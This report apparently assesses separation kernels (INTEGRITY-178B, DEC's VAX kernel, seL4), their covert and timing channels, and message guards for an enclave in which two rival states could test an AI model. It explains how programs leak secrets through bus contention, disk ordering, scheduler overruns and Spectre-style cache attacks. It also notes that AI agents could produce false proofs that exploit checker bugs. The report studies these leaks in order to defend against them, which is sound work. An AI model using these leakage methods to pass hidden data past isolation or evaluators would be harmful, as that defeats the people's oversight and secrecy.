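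If an approved kernel moved to different hardware with its software unchanged, the team thought a full re-evaluation unnecessary but recommended considering a penetration test, in which experts attack the system. If the kernel's code changed, evaluators had to re-examine the affected functions. If a developer combined several approved components, someone had to analyse the connections between them, and even then the whole system could not be called "high robustness". An official called an accreditor decided whether to accept the remaining risk. The accreditor also made the final decision on covert channels, some of which the team considered impossible to eliminate. The two-state enclave would need two accreditors, each with a veto.

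Some of NSA's advice on tampering would be even harder for two rival states to share. NSA recommended that only US persons cleared for all the data on the system have physical access to it, but nobody has clearance from both states. It also suggested a "blind buy", in which the customer orders under a false name so that the supplier does not know which units to sabotage. The two states could buy ordinary parts this way, perhaps with each side choosing some at random.

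### What the protection profile required

Work on the profile that the NSA team was waiting for had started in 2003. The NSA gave the job to analysts from MITRE and the Naval Postgraduate School, who began with an unpublished draft from an industry group. The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which protected US government systems, published the result in 2007 as the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (SKPP). A private laboratory, COACT, evaluated the profile between December 2006 and July 2007, according to the *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03*.

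A kernel that meets the profile reads its rules from a file called a configuration vector. The file assigns programs, memory and processor time to partitions and lists the permitted information flows. The supplier must provide a tool that shows the file in readable form, converts it for the machine without changing its meaning, and seals it against tampering. This suits two states that want to agree on the rules line by line. But the profile leaves others to judge whether the rules make sense for a given purpose.

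The SKPP's flow rules, which use one table for partitions and another for individual programs and resources, became weaker during drafting. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (2010), by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the SKPP, describes how the first version allowed a flow only if both tables permitted it. In September 2006 the NSA told them to let entries for individual programs override the partition table. The published version was a compromise that lets a configuration enforce either table or both. If it enforces only the table for individual programs, an entry there can permit a flow that the partition table forbids. Two states would therefore need to confirm that the kernel is enforcing the partition table, which is short enough that an outsider can hope to understand it.

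The authors took most of the assurance requirements from EAL 6 and some from EAL 7, the top two grades of the Common Criteria, and then wrote or modified 19 more. Among other things, the supplier had to provide:

- a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal description of the kernel's interface;
- tests that reached down to the source code;
- evidence about the hardware as well as the software;
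- delivery with a cryptographic check, with the keys sent by a separate route.

The NSA reserved the penetration tests, the covert-channel analysis and the approval of the cryptography for itself. For this profile, the United States would recognise only certificates from its own scheme, and other countries had no duty to recognise the American ones, a problem discussed in a later section.

The directorate also warned that conformance "by itself, does not offer sufficient confidence" that a larger system protects national security information. The designers of that system still had to do their own security engineering.

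### The evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B

Green Hills Software, a California company, submitted INTEGRITY-178B, a real-time operating system with no file system, command line or user logins. The "178B" matches DO-178B, a US standard for the safety of aviation software. The company already had documentation for the standard's Level A, though the NSA had said in 2005 that meeting DO-178B does not count as a security evaluation.

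The evaluation ran under the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US government's programme for Common Criteria evaluations. The laboratory, part of the large US contractor SAIC, finished its work in April 2008. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) describes how the laboratory had to invent a substantial part of its method during the evaluation, because no standard procedures existed for many of the profile's requirements. NIAP's validators approved these additions and convened a panel three times to review the evidence in detail.

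Green Hills supplied a fully automated set of tests. Extra code recorded which instructions and decision points the tests reached, so the company could confirm that the tests covered every instruction and branch. The SAIC evaluators installed the system from its manuals, ran the whole set themselves and read the tests' source code. They added little testing of their own, mostly of the tools customers would use to configure the kernel.

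Full coverage of this kind is rare and valuable, but a test can execute every instruction without trying every combination of inputs, and a timing channel can exist in code that always produces correct output. The NSA provided a different kind of evidence by attacking the product. Its team installed the kernel and used the kinds of tools SAIC had used, along with some of its own. The team finished in August 2008 and concluded that the kernel could resist an attacker with "high attack potential", the strongest category in the profile. NIAP published this conclusion without describing the attacks, and the full evaluation report is proprietary. A US programme manager could rely on the NSA's word, but a rival government could not tell a strong result from a weak one, or know whether the NSA had found a flaw and kept quiet about it.

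The approval covered one version of the software on one circuit board, a CompactPCI card with a single PowerPC 750CXe processor. It did not cover drivers with full access to the machine, although a customer could put other drivers in partitions. A second evaluation, which ended in January 2011, covered a newer version of the software on the same model of board.

The two validation reports differ on whether the card's security depends on other devices. In 2008, NIAP stated that the card drew power from the PCI bus, the connection it shares with other devices, but had no security dependency on the bus or on those devices. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) instead warns that a customer may have to trust some of the other devices on the bus because of how the PCI hardware works. It adds that giving a partition control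 of certain devices may require trusting that partition too. The board model had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that the first report was too optimistic. The 2005 guidance had described this kind of problem for DMA, but the evaluators missed it despite carefully evaluating a small system.

### No assurance level, or EAL 6+

Both validation reports state that INTEGRITY-178B does not technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for the same product gives its assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness".

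The reports are correct under a strict reading of the rules. A product reaches EAL 6 by meeting a fixed list of requirements, and the SKPP had replaced some of these with its own versions. Nguyen, Levin and Irvine had explained in *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile* that a profile for separation kernels needed such changes. Early drafts of the SKPP discussed an EAL 6+ rating, but the idea was dropped because nobody at the NSA had worked out whether the new requirements amounted to EAL 6 with additions. One reference to EAL 6+ remained in the published text because of an editing mistake.

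When the 2008 approval appeared with an EAL 6+ rating, Levin and colleagues, who had written the profile, asked NIAP to explain. NIAP replied that December that the product's security specification "covers the intent of all EAL6 and some EAL7 requirements". This did not satisfy them, because the specification contained no EAL claim and nobody had published a rule for converting its requirements into an EAL.

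Green Hills used the rating in its marketing. In Dark Reading's *Secure OS Gets Highest NSA Rating, Goes Commercial*, David Chandler, head of a new Green Hills subsidiary, called it the highest that any operating system had received. He said that Windows and Linux, both rated EAL 4+, protected only against "inadvertent and casual" attempts to breach security.

NIAP's reply is a reasonable summary of how much work the evaluators did. The profile drew on both EAL 6 and EAL 7, and it covered hardware that an EAL 7 evaluation could leave out. But a grade is meant to let people who did not see the work compare products, and this one depended on the certifier's judgement, which outsiders could not check. Two rival states using such a certificate would have to ignore the grade and agree on the list of requirements.

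### The assumption about covert channels

The profile's most important limit for the two-state enclave is A.COVERT_CHANNELS, an assumption about how customers will use a kernel. If the kernel has any covert storage or timing channels, the Information Assurance Directorate assumes that every program on the machine has "assurance sufficient to outweigh the risk" of its using them to break the security policy. The validation reports for INTEGRITY-178B repeat the assumption.

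Under this assumption, the assurance a program needs depends on the data it can reach, so not every program must be of the highest quality. A covert channel needs a sender that has a secret, so a program that handles only public weather data needs little assurance as a possible sender, while one that reads Top Secret files needs a lot. If the remaining channels are slow and the data has modest value, an accreditor may reasonably accept software of ordinary quality.

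The assumption does not fit well with the 2005 guidance. In Scenario B, NSA recommended only basic robustness for the program that assembles the Top Secret picture, because it considered the program a low risk to secrecy. The kernel blocks direct leaks, but the program could still signal through a covert channel to an unclassified partition on the same processor. The NSA team addressed this by asking for a covert-channel analysis and leaving the decision to the accreditor. In practice, the team could also rely on American contractors not to deliberately plant a program that would signal this way.

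In the enclave, the assumption fails for both programs. State A's serving code must read State B's test questions, and State B has good reason to think the code might leak them. State B's test program receives the model's answers, and it could also receive any secret that leaks from the serving code's partition. It could also try to infer something about the weights from the timing of shared hardware. Neither government could certify its own program to the other's satisfaction without showing the source code, so each would be using the kernel outside the conditions under which the NSA approved it.

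The kernel might still be useful to the two states. The profile also lists covert channels among the threats products must address. According to NIAP's validators, INTEGRITY-178B could eliminate most covert channels and reduce the capacity of the rest "to below any desired bandwidth", at some loss of performance. The states could therefore rely on a numerical limit on leakage instead of trusting the programs. A later section describes how other kernels have tried to control timing channels.

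The limit would have to be very low to protect short secrets. During a week-long test, a channel carrying one bit every 39 minutes could leak a 256-bit key. The loss of speed also matters more in an enclave running a large AI model than in an aircraft computer with a fixed, modest job.

Customers could not easily work out the right settings on their own. The administrator's manual gave only an overview of the trade-off between speed and leakage. The detailed analysis was in a report that Green Hills wrote for the evaluators and did not normally give to customers. In 2008 the company promised to help with the calculation under contract. By 2011 NIAP was telling customers they would need "special arrangements".

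The later report also disclosed that the system was evaluated with the larger of the processor's caches, the level-2 cache, switched off, partly to stop programs from using it as a covert channel. The validators expected that customers might want to turn it on for speed and warned that this could seriously affect security. A customer who did so would be using an unevaluated and untested configuration, which the 2005 guidance had advised against.

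### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

The NSA withdrew the SKPP in 2011, the year of the second certificate, and stopped certifying particular operating systems, including separation kernels, against it. At least one other company, Wind River, had been trying to get a kernel certified in 2009.

NSA explained in its notice that existing evaluations had revealed difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when applied to complex commodity platforms". The head of the Information Assurance Directorate approved the withdrawal based on research by the directorate's vulnerability analysts. One of the papers behind the decision was *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations*.

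INTEGRITY-178B illustrates these difficulties. One was "assurance maintenance", which means keeping an approval valid as a product changes. Green Hills received its second certificate 29 months after the first validation report, for new software on a model of board that evaluators had already examined. A supplier of ordinary workstations may change processors and firmware several times in that period. Another difficulty was scale. The approved card had one processor core, its second cache was turned off, and no drivers ran with full privileges. A workstation has several cores, large shared caches, a graphics processor and many devices that use DMA, often with firmware that the kernel's supplier has never seen.

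The notice mentions no flaw in INTEGRITY-178B, and the NSA's reasons are compatible with the kernel being as strong as its certificate implied. Those reasons are still discouraging for the two-state enclave. An AI server is much more like a workstation than like the approved card, and its makers replace the design every year or two. The NSA had the source code and the supplier's cooperation, and it needed to satisfy only itself, yet it found the process too expensive to continue on complicated machines.

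### What the certificate is worth now

After the withdrawal, buyers and sellers of separation kernels were left to argue over what the old certificates meant. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* presents "EAL 6+ High Robustness" as a selling point and cites the NSA's profile as a complete set of requirements for separation kernels. There is a fair case for this view, because ending the programme did not invalidate the tests, the formal models or the attacks by the NSA's own experts, and few operating systems have been through anything comparable. A company that has designed a kernel to meet these requirements has probably also kept the methods and many of the people.

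One reason not to rely on the certificate is that it covers only "the specific version(s) and release of the product in its evaluated configuration". That configuration is now more than fifteen years old. A newer version on a multicore processor has different code, hardware and covert channels. Attackers have also learned a great deal since 2011. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, showed that programs could use a processor's caches to read data they had no permission to see. In 2005, the NSA team had discounted this risk for leftover data.

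The INTEGRITY-178B certificate is good evidence that a small team can build a kernel that withstands months of expert examination, as long as the hardware stays simple. It is weak evidence about the security of any product on sale today, and weaker still if the product runs hostile code, because the evaluation assumed that the programs deserved some trust.

The United States has not issued a new protection profile for separation kernels, so a supplier cannot now get the certificate that INTEGRITY-178B received. In Europe, evaluation has continued under the ordinary Common Criteria levels. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has certified versions of PikeOS, a separation kernel from the German company SYSGO, most recently at EAL 5+. The German certificate uses a standard level, so outsiders can look up what the evaluators had to do, which they could not do for the American "EAL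 6+". But one government issued it, and a rival of Germany's allies would have to decide how much to rely on it.

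## Timing channels in two high-assurance kernels, DEC's VAX kernel and seL4

Green Hills did not publish its detailed analysis of covert channels, so outsiders cannot tell how fast a hostile program could leak data through INTEGRITY-178B. Two other projects published much more. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built a kernel for its VAX computers, measured how quickly programs could secretly signal to each other through it, and found a way to slow the signalling. In 2013 the Australian team behind a small kernel called seL4 proved that its code blocks kinds of leak other than timing channels. Researchers are now trying to extend the proof to timing channels.

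### Virtual machines on a VAX

DEC's kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes how it preserved the standard interfaces of DEC's VMS and ULTRIX-32 operating systems so that customers could keep using their existing applications. One virtual machine could hold Secret data while another held Unclassified data. DEC was aiming for A1, the top grade in the Orange Book.

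DEC's VAX kernel is closer to the two-state enclave than an aircraft computer running a few custom programs is, because it had to contain whole commercial operating systems and whatever the customer installed on them. It had almost 50,000 executable statements, while Rushby thought a few thousand lines of code would be enough for a separation kernel.

### Signals through the disk and the memory bus

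Two virtual machines that cannot read each other's files may still use the same disk. Suppose the Secret machine reads a block near the inner edge of the disk, which moves the disk's arm there. The Unclassified machine then asks for two blocks at once, one near the inner edge and one near the outer edge. To save time, the disk serves the request nearer the arm first. The Unclassified machine can tell from the order of the replies where the arm was, which gives it one bit of information without a clock.

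A much faster route was the memory bus, which connects the processors to memory. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains how it works on a computer with several processors. During each millisecond, a Secret program sends a 1 by flooding the bus with requests or a 0 by making none. An Unclassified program on another processor makes requests constantly and times them. If its requests slow down, it records a 1.

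This channel carries 1,000 bits per second, ten times the rate the Department of Defense considered high, and would leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second. Neither program breaks an access rule, and the kernel cannot simply forbid either one to use memory.

### Fuzzy time

The receiver on the bus needs something to time its requests against. DEC therefore made every clock available to programs unreliable, a technique Hu (1992) named fuzzy time.

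Any regular event, such as the signal that a disk has finished reading, can serve as a clock, so hiding the system clock was not enough. DEC's kernel intercepted all such events and held them until the next tick of its own clock, which ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The kernel also rounded the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second.

The Unclassified program could now take only about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Using more than two levels of traffic would help the sender little, because each reading would carry only four bits even if the receiver could distinguish 16 levels. Each processor also had its own fuzzy clock, so the sender could not detect when the receiver's readings began and ended.

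DEC reported that fuzzy time cut the bus channel to less than ten bits per second. The engineers told Gray that they got this figure by writing a sending program and a receiving program, running them on the real machine and measuring the speed. Such a test gives only a lower bound on a channel's capacity, because a cleverer pair of programs might send data faster.

DEC and Gray both found the true maximum too hard to calculate. In a tenth of a second the sender can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of traffic, and an analyst would have to find the best way of using them all. Trostle (1993) instead built a simplified model of a fuzzy-time system and used it to predict a channel of roughly 50 bits per second with DEC's 20-millisecond ticks. He suggested redesigning the scheduler to close or reduce this channel, which may not be the one DEC tested. Even so, a customer who took ten bits per second as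 the limit for the whole machine could have been wrong by a factor of five.

The reliability of a measured leakage rate depends on the skill of the people who tried to exploit the channel. State A has little reason to believe that the kernel's builders are as good at this as State B's intelligence service.

### What fuzzy time cost

DEC put the loss of processor time at 5–6% on its benchmarks. Gray thought this left out the effect on waiting times. A program's request to the disk waits for one tick, and the reply waits for another. With ticks 20 milliseconds apart, each wait averages at least 10 milliseconds. A program that reads 100 blocks one after another would lose two seconds or more.

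Programs that need accurate time cannot run on such a system. The kernel also needs a steady supply of random numbers. DEC used a lower-quality generator to get enough, although anyone who can predict the ticks can largely undo the protection. Shared memory was also a problem, because an Unclassified program could record each of its ticks in memory that a Secret program could read. The Secret program could then synchronise with it to leak data. DEC planned to delay those reads too.

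Gray proposed a method whose leakage an analyst can calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, the hardware chooses at random between a secure mode, which partitions the processors' use of the bus, and an ordinary mode, in which they compete for it. Choosing the secure mode more often reduces both leakage and performance by known amounts, and choosing it every time closes the bus channel. Programs keep accurate clocks. Two rival states might prefer this method even if it were slower, because each could check the calculation.

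Fuzzy time would also be hard to use in an AI server. The serving code exchanges signals with its accelerator chips many times to produce one word, and a 20-millisecond delay on each exchange would make the server too slow to use. The states could avoid this by giving all the accelerators to the model's partition and blurring time only at the partition's edge. An observer outside the machine with an ordinary clock could still see when the score comes out. Trostle's paper included a network with one such host. Releasing the score at a time agreed in advance would deal with that case. The timing of replies between networks comes up again with the NRL Pump.

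### Why DEC cancelled the kernel

DEC began the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and started full field tests with outside users in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers were confident of an A1 rating even though they had not finished the formal specification. DEC cancelled the product in 1990.

In *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012), Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko drew lessons from the project on access control, layering, keeping a system minimal and verifying assurance. Lipner had been the manager responsible for cancelling the project, and in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) he attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market.

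Several things had shrunk that market. By 1989 the kernel's hardware was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer machines. Potential customers disliked the lack of Ethernet, which the developers had left out to save time. Most of them were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations. US export controls on systems rated B3 or A1 would probably have blocked many foreign sales, even to close NATO allies.

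Some of those involved disagreed with Lipner and thought there were enough buyers. But other vendors had difficulties too. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies. By 1990 only SCOMP and one other general-purpose operating system had completed an evaluation at B2 or above.

Two governments could pay for a kernel that no market would support. Ageing hardware would be a harder problem, because DEC's kernel took eight years to get from conception to field test, and AI chips would go through several generations in that time. Export controls could also be an obstacle, since a government that would not sell a secure kernel to its allies would be unlikely to give a rival the source code. seL4 avoids that obstacle because its code and proofs have been open to anyone since 2014.

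### What the seL4 proof establishes

The seL4 proof has two main stages. In the first, completed in 2009, the team wrote an abstract specification of everything the kernel should do and proved that the C code does nothing else. If execution A s as is the set of states that system A can reach from state s after the steps as, then the code C "refines" the specification A when

execution C s as ⊆ execution A s as, for every s and as.

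This took about 25 person-years. In the second stage, Murray and colleagues proved that the specification satisfies a form of Rushby's intransitive noninterference. The result also holds for the code, because the code refines the specification. They estimated that working on the specification took about a tenth of the effort that a direct proof about the C would have taken.

To use the shortcut, the team had to remove from the specification every open choice whose outcome a program could see. Otherwise, code could satisfy the specification and still leak secrets. For example, if the specification let the kernel give a program either of two free memory slots, code could leak another partition's secret bit by picking the first slot when the bit was 0 and the second when it was 1. Removing these choices took 23 person-months, the security proof took 26, and a new scheduler took two, for a total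 of 51 in the second stage.

The attacker in the proof is similar to the one in the two-state enclave. Murray and colleagues assumed that all software running after start-up is malicious, that the programs work together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code and configuration. Unlike the NSA's profile, which relied on some trust in the programs, seL4's proof needs none for the channels it covers.

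INTEGRITY-178B also had a machine-checked proof about information flow, but the proof was about a detailed, hand-written model. The link between the model and the code was a careful but informal argument, so a mistake in the code could break the isolation without affecting the proof.

A rival government can also check the seL4 security proof for itself, which it cannot do with the NSA's penetration tests. The proof has 27,756 lines, and a program called Isabelle checks every step. The government therefore doesn't have to trust the people who wrote the proof, but it does have to understand the theorem and the assumptions the proof depends on.

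### The configuration it needs

seL4 is a general-purpose kernel, and some of its ordinary features leak. The proof applies only if the system's designers set it up in a particular way:

- Partitions take turns in a fixed order, each with a fixed length of time.
- The only interrupt is the timer's. A program that uses a device must keep checking whether the device has finished.
- Devices do not use direct memory access.
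- Channels between partitions run one way, and nobody can remove them once the system has started.

The last rule came from a leak that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object, such as a message channel, when the last program holding a permission for it gives that permission up. Suppose partitions A and B both hold one. When A gives up its permission, the kernel does more work if B has already given up its own, and A can detect the difference. The remedy was to keep a spare copy of every such permission where no partition can reach it, so no partition ever holds the last one.

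A start-up program with complete control of the machine creates the partitions, hands out the permissions and then removes itself. The proof covers only what happens after that, so both states would have to examine this program as closely as the kernel.

The ban on direct memory access is the hardest condition for an AI server to meet. Murray and colleagues hoped that an IOMMU, the kind of hardware the NSA had suggested for confining devices that access memory directly, might later let them relax the ban. The proof also covers only a single-processor machine in a physically secure place, and State A's own building would not be physically secure for State B.

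### What it assumes

In 2013 the seL4 team assumed that the compiler that turns C into machine code, 450 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the machine, and the hardware were all correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) described an automatic proof that the compiled program does what the C code does, which would expose a faulty or sabotaged compiler. The team still assumed that the other three were correct, along with the kernel's management of the processor's caches.

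By then the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, roughly 50 for every line of the kernel. The team had kept them up to date through almost a decade of changes. This is encouraging, since the NSA had given up on keeping certificates current for complicated products, but the team had only one small kernel to maintain.

### Why timing lies outside the proof

The mathematical model of the machine includes a series of timer interrupts, so partitions can tell that time is passing, but it has no clock and does not represent how long an instruction takes. If one partition slows another's work without changing any result, the model does not capture the slowdown.

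Murray and colleagues knew that seL4 had timing channels. One came from the scheduler. seL4 ignores interrupts while it handles a program's request, so a partition that makes a request just before its time runs out will overrun, and the next partition will start late. The first partition can send one bit at each switch by choosing whether to overrun. As a remedy, the kernel could refuse requests near the end of a partition's turn. Shared caches were another channel. The team left both channels for the designers of each system to address, because the remedies slow the system, and doubted that anyone could fully prevent timing channels on ordinary modern hardware.

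### Time protection

Researchers at the University of New South Wales have since tried to make the kernel responsible for timing, as it already is for memory, an approach they call time protection. DEC had made it harder to read a clock, whereas time protection removes the differences a clock would reveal, in three steps.

First, when one partition's turn ends, the kernel empties the small caches inside the processor core and resets other records of recent activity, such as those used to predict which way a program will branch. The core is then in the same state for the next partition, whatever the previous one did.

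Large caches take too long to empty, so seL4 divides them. A memory page's address determines which parts of the cache it can occupy. The kernel sorts pages into "colours" by those parts and gives each partition different colours, so one partition's data cannot push out another's. The kernel's own code also leaves traces in the cache, so each partition gets its own copy of the kernel.

The third step is padding, in which the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next partition. Emptying a cache takes longer when the previous partition has changed more of the data in it, so without padding that partition would again control when the next one starts. If switching takes 50 microseconds in the worst case, the machine loses at most 0.5% of its time when partitions switch every 10 milliseconds, and 5% when they switch every millisecond.

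Qian Ge and colleagues, who first built this into seL4, tested it on Intel and Arm processors using programs written to leak. Most of the channels shrank to almost nothing, and ordinary programs ran only a few per cent slower on average. One channel through a cache remained on the Intel chip. The likely cause was the prefetcher, which loads data that a program may need next and which software could not reset.

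Time protection also does not stop two programs on different cores from competing for the memory bus, the channel DEC measured in the 1980s. The remedy is never to run them at the same time. That would suit the two-state enclave, because the evaluator's program has little to do while the model is answering. It could hand over a batch of questions, stop, and start again to score the answers. The two programs would then switch a few times per test instead of a hundred times per second, so the kernel would have time for a very thorough reset at each switch.

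### Spectre and the assumption about hardware

The channels described so far need a sender designed to leak information. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 instead use side channels, through which an attacker extracts information from a program meant to keep it secret.

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor to predict wrongly while it is running the victim's code. The processor then reads a memory location that depends on a secret, and the attacker works out which location by timing accesses to the cache. Meltdown was a more direct attack, in which an ordinary program on many Intel chips could start using data from the kernel's memory before the processor had checked whether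 the program had permission.

The seL4 proof still holds after these attacks, because it covers only machines that match its model, and the model describes the results of instructions but not the traces they leave in the cache. A chip can follow its manual exactly and still be vulnerable to Spectre, so "the hardware is correct" is too vague an assumption for the two states to rely on. They would need to specify which traces a processor may leave, and then satisfy themselves that a particular chip leaves no others. Only the manufacturer can easily check that, and it may answer to one of the two governments.

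Intel's enclaves had the same weakness. Later in 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to read the enclaves' contents and extract the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with those keys can forge a statement that an enclave is running the agreed code.

### Proofs and processors in 2026

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that his group is still working to prove that seL4 enforces time protection if the processor provides certain basic operations, such as a dependable reset. The group is adding the requirements for time protection to seL4's existing proofs. It is also developing time-protected communication for one-way channels, so that the receiver cannot signal back to the sender. The enclave would need something similar between the model and the program that releases the score.

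Suitable processors exist as research designs. One team added a single reset instruction to an open-source core that uses RISC-V, a publicly available instruction set, and closed all five channels it tested. Both states could also read an open design, though they would still have to confirm that the factory had built what it describes.

Proofcraft, a company that maintains seL4's proofs, has meanwhile extended the older proofs to newer hardware. Proofcraft (2026) announced in August that it had finished the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. For the same design, Proofcraft had completed the correctness proof in 2024 and, in 2025, the proof that programs cannot make unauthorised changes. It had only begun its proof of system start-up, when one program controls everything.

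### Hostile code on a helicopter

The best field test of seL4 came from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Boeing put seL4 on the mission computer of its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The camera software ran on ordinary Linux in its own partition.

DARPA's professional testers started with full administrator's rights over that partition's Linux system, as though they had already broken in. They also had details of the design and six weeks to work. They tried to get out and interfere with the rest of the helicopter but failed. In a later trial, an attack from the camera partition during a flight also did not affect the flight systems.

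These testers were trying to do damage, unlike the vetted contractors who write most military code, and they had the same position in the system that State B's test program would have in the enclave. But their goal was to take control of an aircraft, and the test did not measure how many bits per second a partition could leak through timing. A helicopter's mission computer is also far simpler than an AI server, and an intelligence service could spend years on an attack, while the testers had six weeks.

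### Whether AI has made kernel proofs cheap

Few teams have been able to devote 25 person-years to a kernel of under 10,000 lines. AI has greatly reduced the human labor needed for some related work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software that runs without an operating system, including the encryption protocol behind secure websites. This took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand.

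Applied to seL4's 25 person-years, that ratio would give between 7 and 15 months. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because Philipp's agents proved full correctness only for selected parts. For the rest, they proved that certain runtime errors could not occur. The automatic checker also missed some defects that tests and human review caught.

The evidence about seL4 itself is more mixed. Its proofs range from algebra to security theorems, and *PROMISE* (2026) argues that this range makes them a demanding test for AI. In an experiment reported in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 attempted one representative theorem. Both recognised that it came from seL4 but misused a proof command common in such work, and several rounds of error messages did not help. Newer models have since replaced both. The paper's own system,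 which combines a specially trained model with conventional proof tools, proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

In that benchmark, people had already worked out which theorems to prove. Much of the original 25 person-years went into invariants, facts about the kernel that must always hold and that the main proof relies on. A team starting on a new kernel would have to find its invariants too.

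Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, are now using AI agents to verify a whole kernel, xv6, on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. xv6 is small and was written for teaching, but the model includes direct memory access, the processor's address-translation cache and other things that seL4's original proof assumed away or excluded. A finished proof of this kind, with a published cost, would be the best evidence that AI has made kernel verification cheap. The results on libraries already make that outcome likely.

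Proofs that took less work would help the two states most with keeping assurance up to date as products change, and less with deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their company sells that expertise, but seL4 supports their point, because no further proof about a model without a clock would have revealed a timing channel.

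A state that receives a proof from its rival must also consider whether the proof is false and exploits a bug in the proof checker, since AI agents are good at finding such bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that flaws of this kind in Lean, a widely used proof checker, led to two public post-mortems in August. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. A false proof would have to pass all of them. Murray and colleagues recommended the same precaution for seL4 in 2013, and each state could add its own checker.

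## Radiant Mercury and the filtering of messages between domains

A separation kernel does not examine what passes through its permitted channels, so military systems use guards to do that. The ACCAT Guard of the late 1970s relied on its Security Watch Officer to approve each release. Later guards, including the US Navy's Radiant Mercury, apply written rules to messages in fixed formats and release most of them automatically. The two states need to know what such filters can catch, because the test score would have to pass through one.

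### From watch officers to written rules

Logicon's *FORSCOM Security Monitor (FSM) Computer Program Development Specification* (1981) lists the traffic the ACCAT Guard carried. Users could exchange mail, send database queries that the other computer could process directly, or ask questions in English, which the guard's staff translated into formal queries by hand.

Early tests led Logicon, which built the guard, to look for ways to reduce the officer's workload. Its next guard, the FORSCOM Security Monitor, stood between a Top Secret computer at US Army Forces Command and terminals at less secret sites. If it worked, the Army would not have to pay to upgrade those sites to Top Secret. The guard tracked what each user was doing and automatically passed on any standard prompt from the computer that it recognised exactly in that context. Anything variable, such as the text of a conference message,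 went to a person called a Screener, who had to view all of it, one screen at a time, then approve the release and confirm the approval. Logicon also made the guard block some of the users' commands, because it thought automatic release made this necessary.

Landwehr reported in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security* (1981) that one person screened the traffic for all the terminals. The Army found the system fast enough for tests, though some users complained.

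Landwehr also described problems with human review in SIGMA, a military message system used in an experiment at the US Pacific Command. Users had to confirm any action that could leak information, and most confirmed every request without understanding it or thinking about the consequences. They were ordinary users with other work to do, so trained screeners might do better. But a screener who has approved hundreds of harmless messages in a row is also likely to stop reading carefully.

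By 1981 MITRE was working on guards with no operator, one for planning NASA's space shuttle flights and another for air intelligence in Korea. A guard that runs unattended also has to fail safely. The CIA's *RECON/GUARD Confidence Tests* (2012), a plan the agency has partly declassified, called for testers to unplug parts of a guard at random while it was running.

### Radiant Mercury

Radiant Mercury began in 1992 as a Navy project on command ships and aircraft carriers, according to Nextgov's *Lockheed Wins $45 Million Award for Continued Cross Domain Software Support* (2014). The Pacific and Central Commands and the intelligence agencies later adopted it. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) lists its main functions as sanitising messages (removing or blurring the sensitive parts), downgrading what remains to a lower classification, and translating between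 the formats that different military systems use.

By 2015 Radiant Mercury served more than 420 sites, and its users included a missile-warning programme and the Army's system for tracking friendly forces. Lockheed Martin (2010), its maker, said it could process hundreds of data formats. It is still in use. EnvZone's *Lockheed Martin to Provide Continued RADMERC Maintenance and Security Support* (2025) records a $12 million addition to the support contract in February 2025, and HigherGov's *N0003919D0006 Indefinite Delivery Contract* lists the P-8A patrol aircraft among the systems covered.

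Government officials watch the manufacturer test each new version of Radiant Mercury before an independent team repeats the tests. Laboratories at the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency then run the certification tests, while customers with their own laboratories try the software. The Navy's 2015 schedule allowed about a year between the certification test of version 7.0 and its delivery.

Lockheed Martin (2015) counted allied forces among Radiant Mercury's users, so the guard has a long record of passing data between friendly governments. Both laboratories that certified it belonged to the United States. The number of sites using it is good evidence that commanders find it useful and that US officials accept the risk. But the published documents give no results from attacks on the guard, so the number of sites is poor evidence of how it would withstand a hostile sender.

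### One message through the guard

The best public description of how such a guard works is a Lockheed Martin patent application, *Automatic information sanitizer* (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2002). The system it describes is probably Radiant Mercury or a close relative, since the two share a manufacturer, a purpose and a message-parsing component called MAG.

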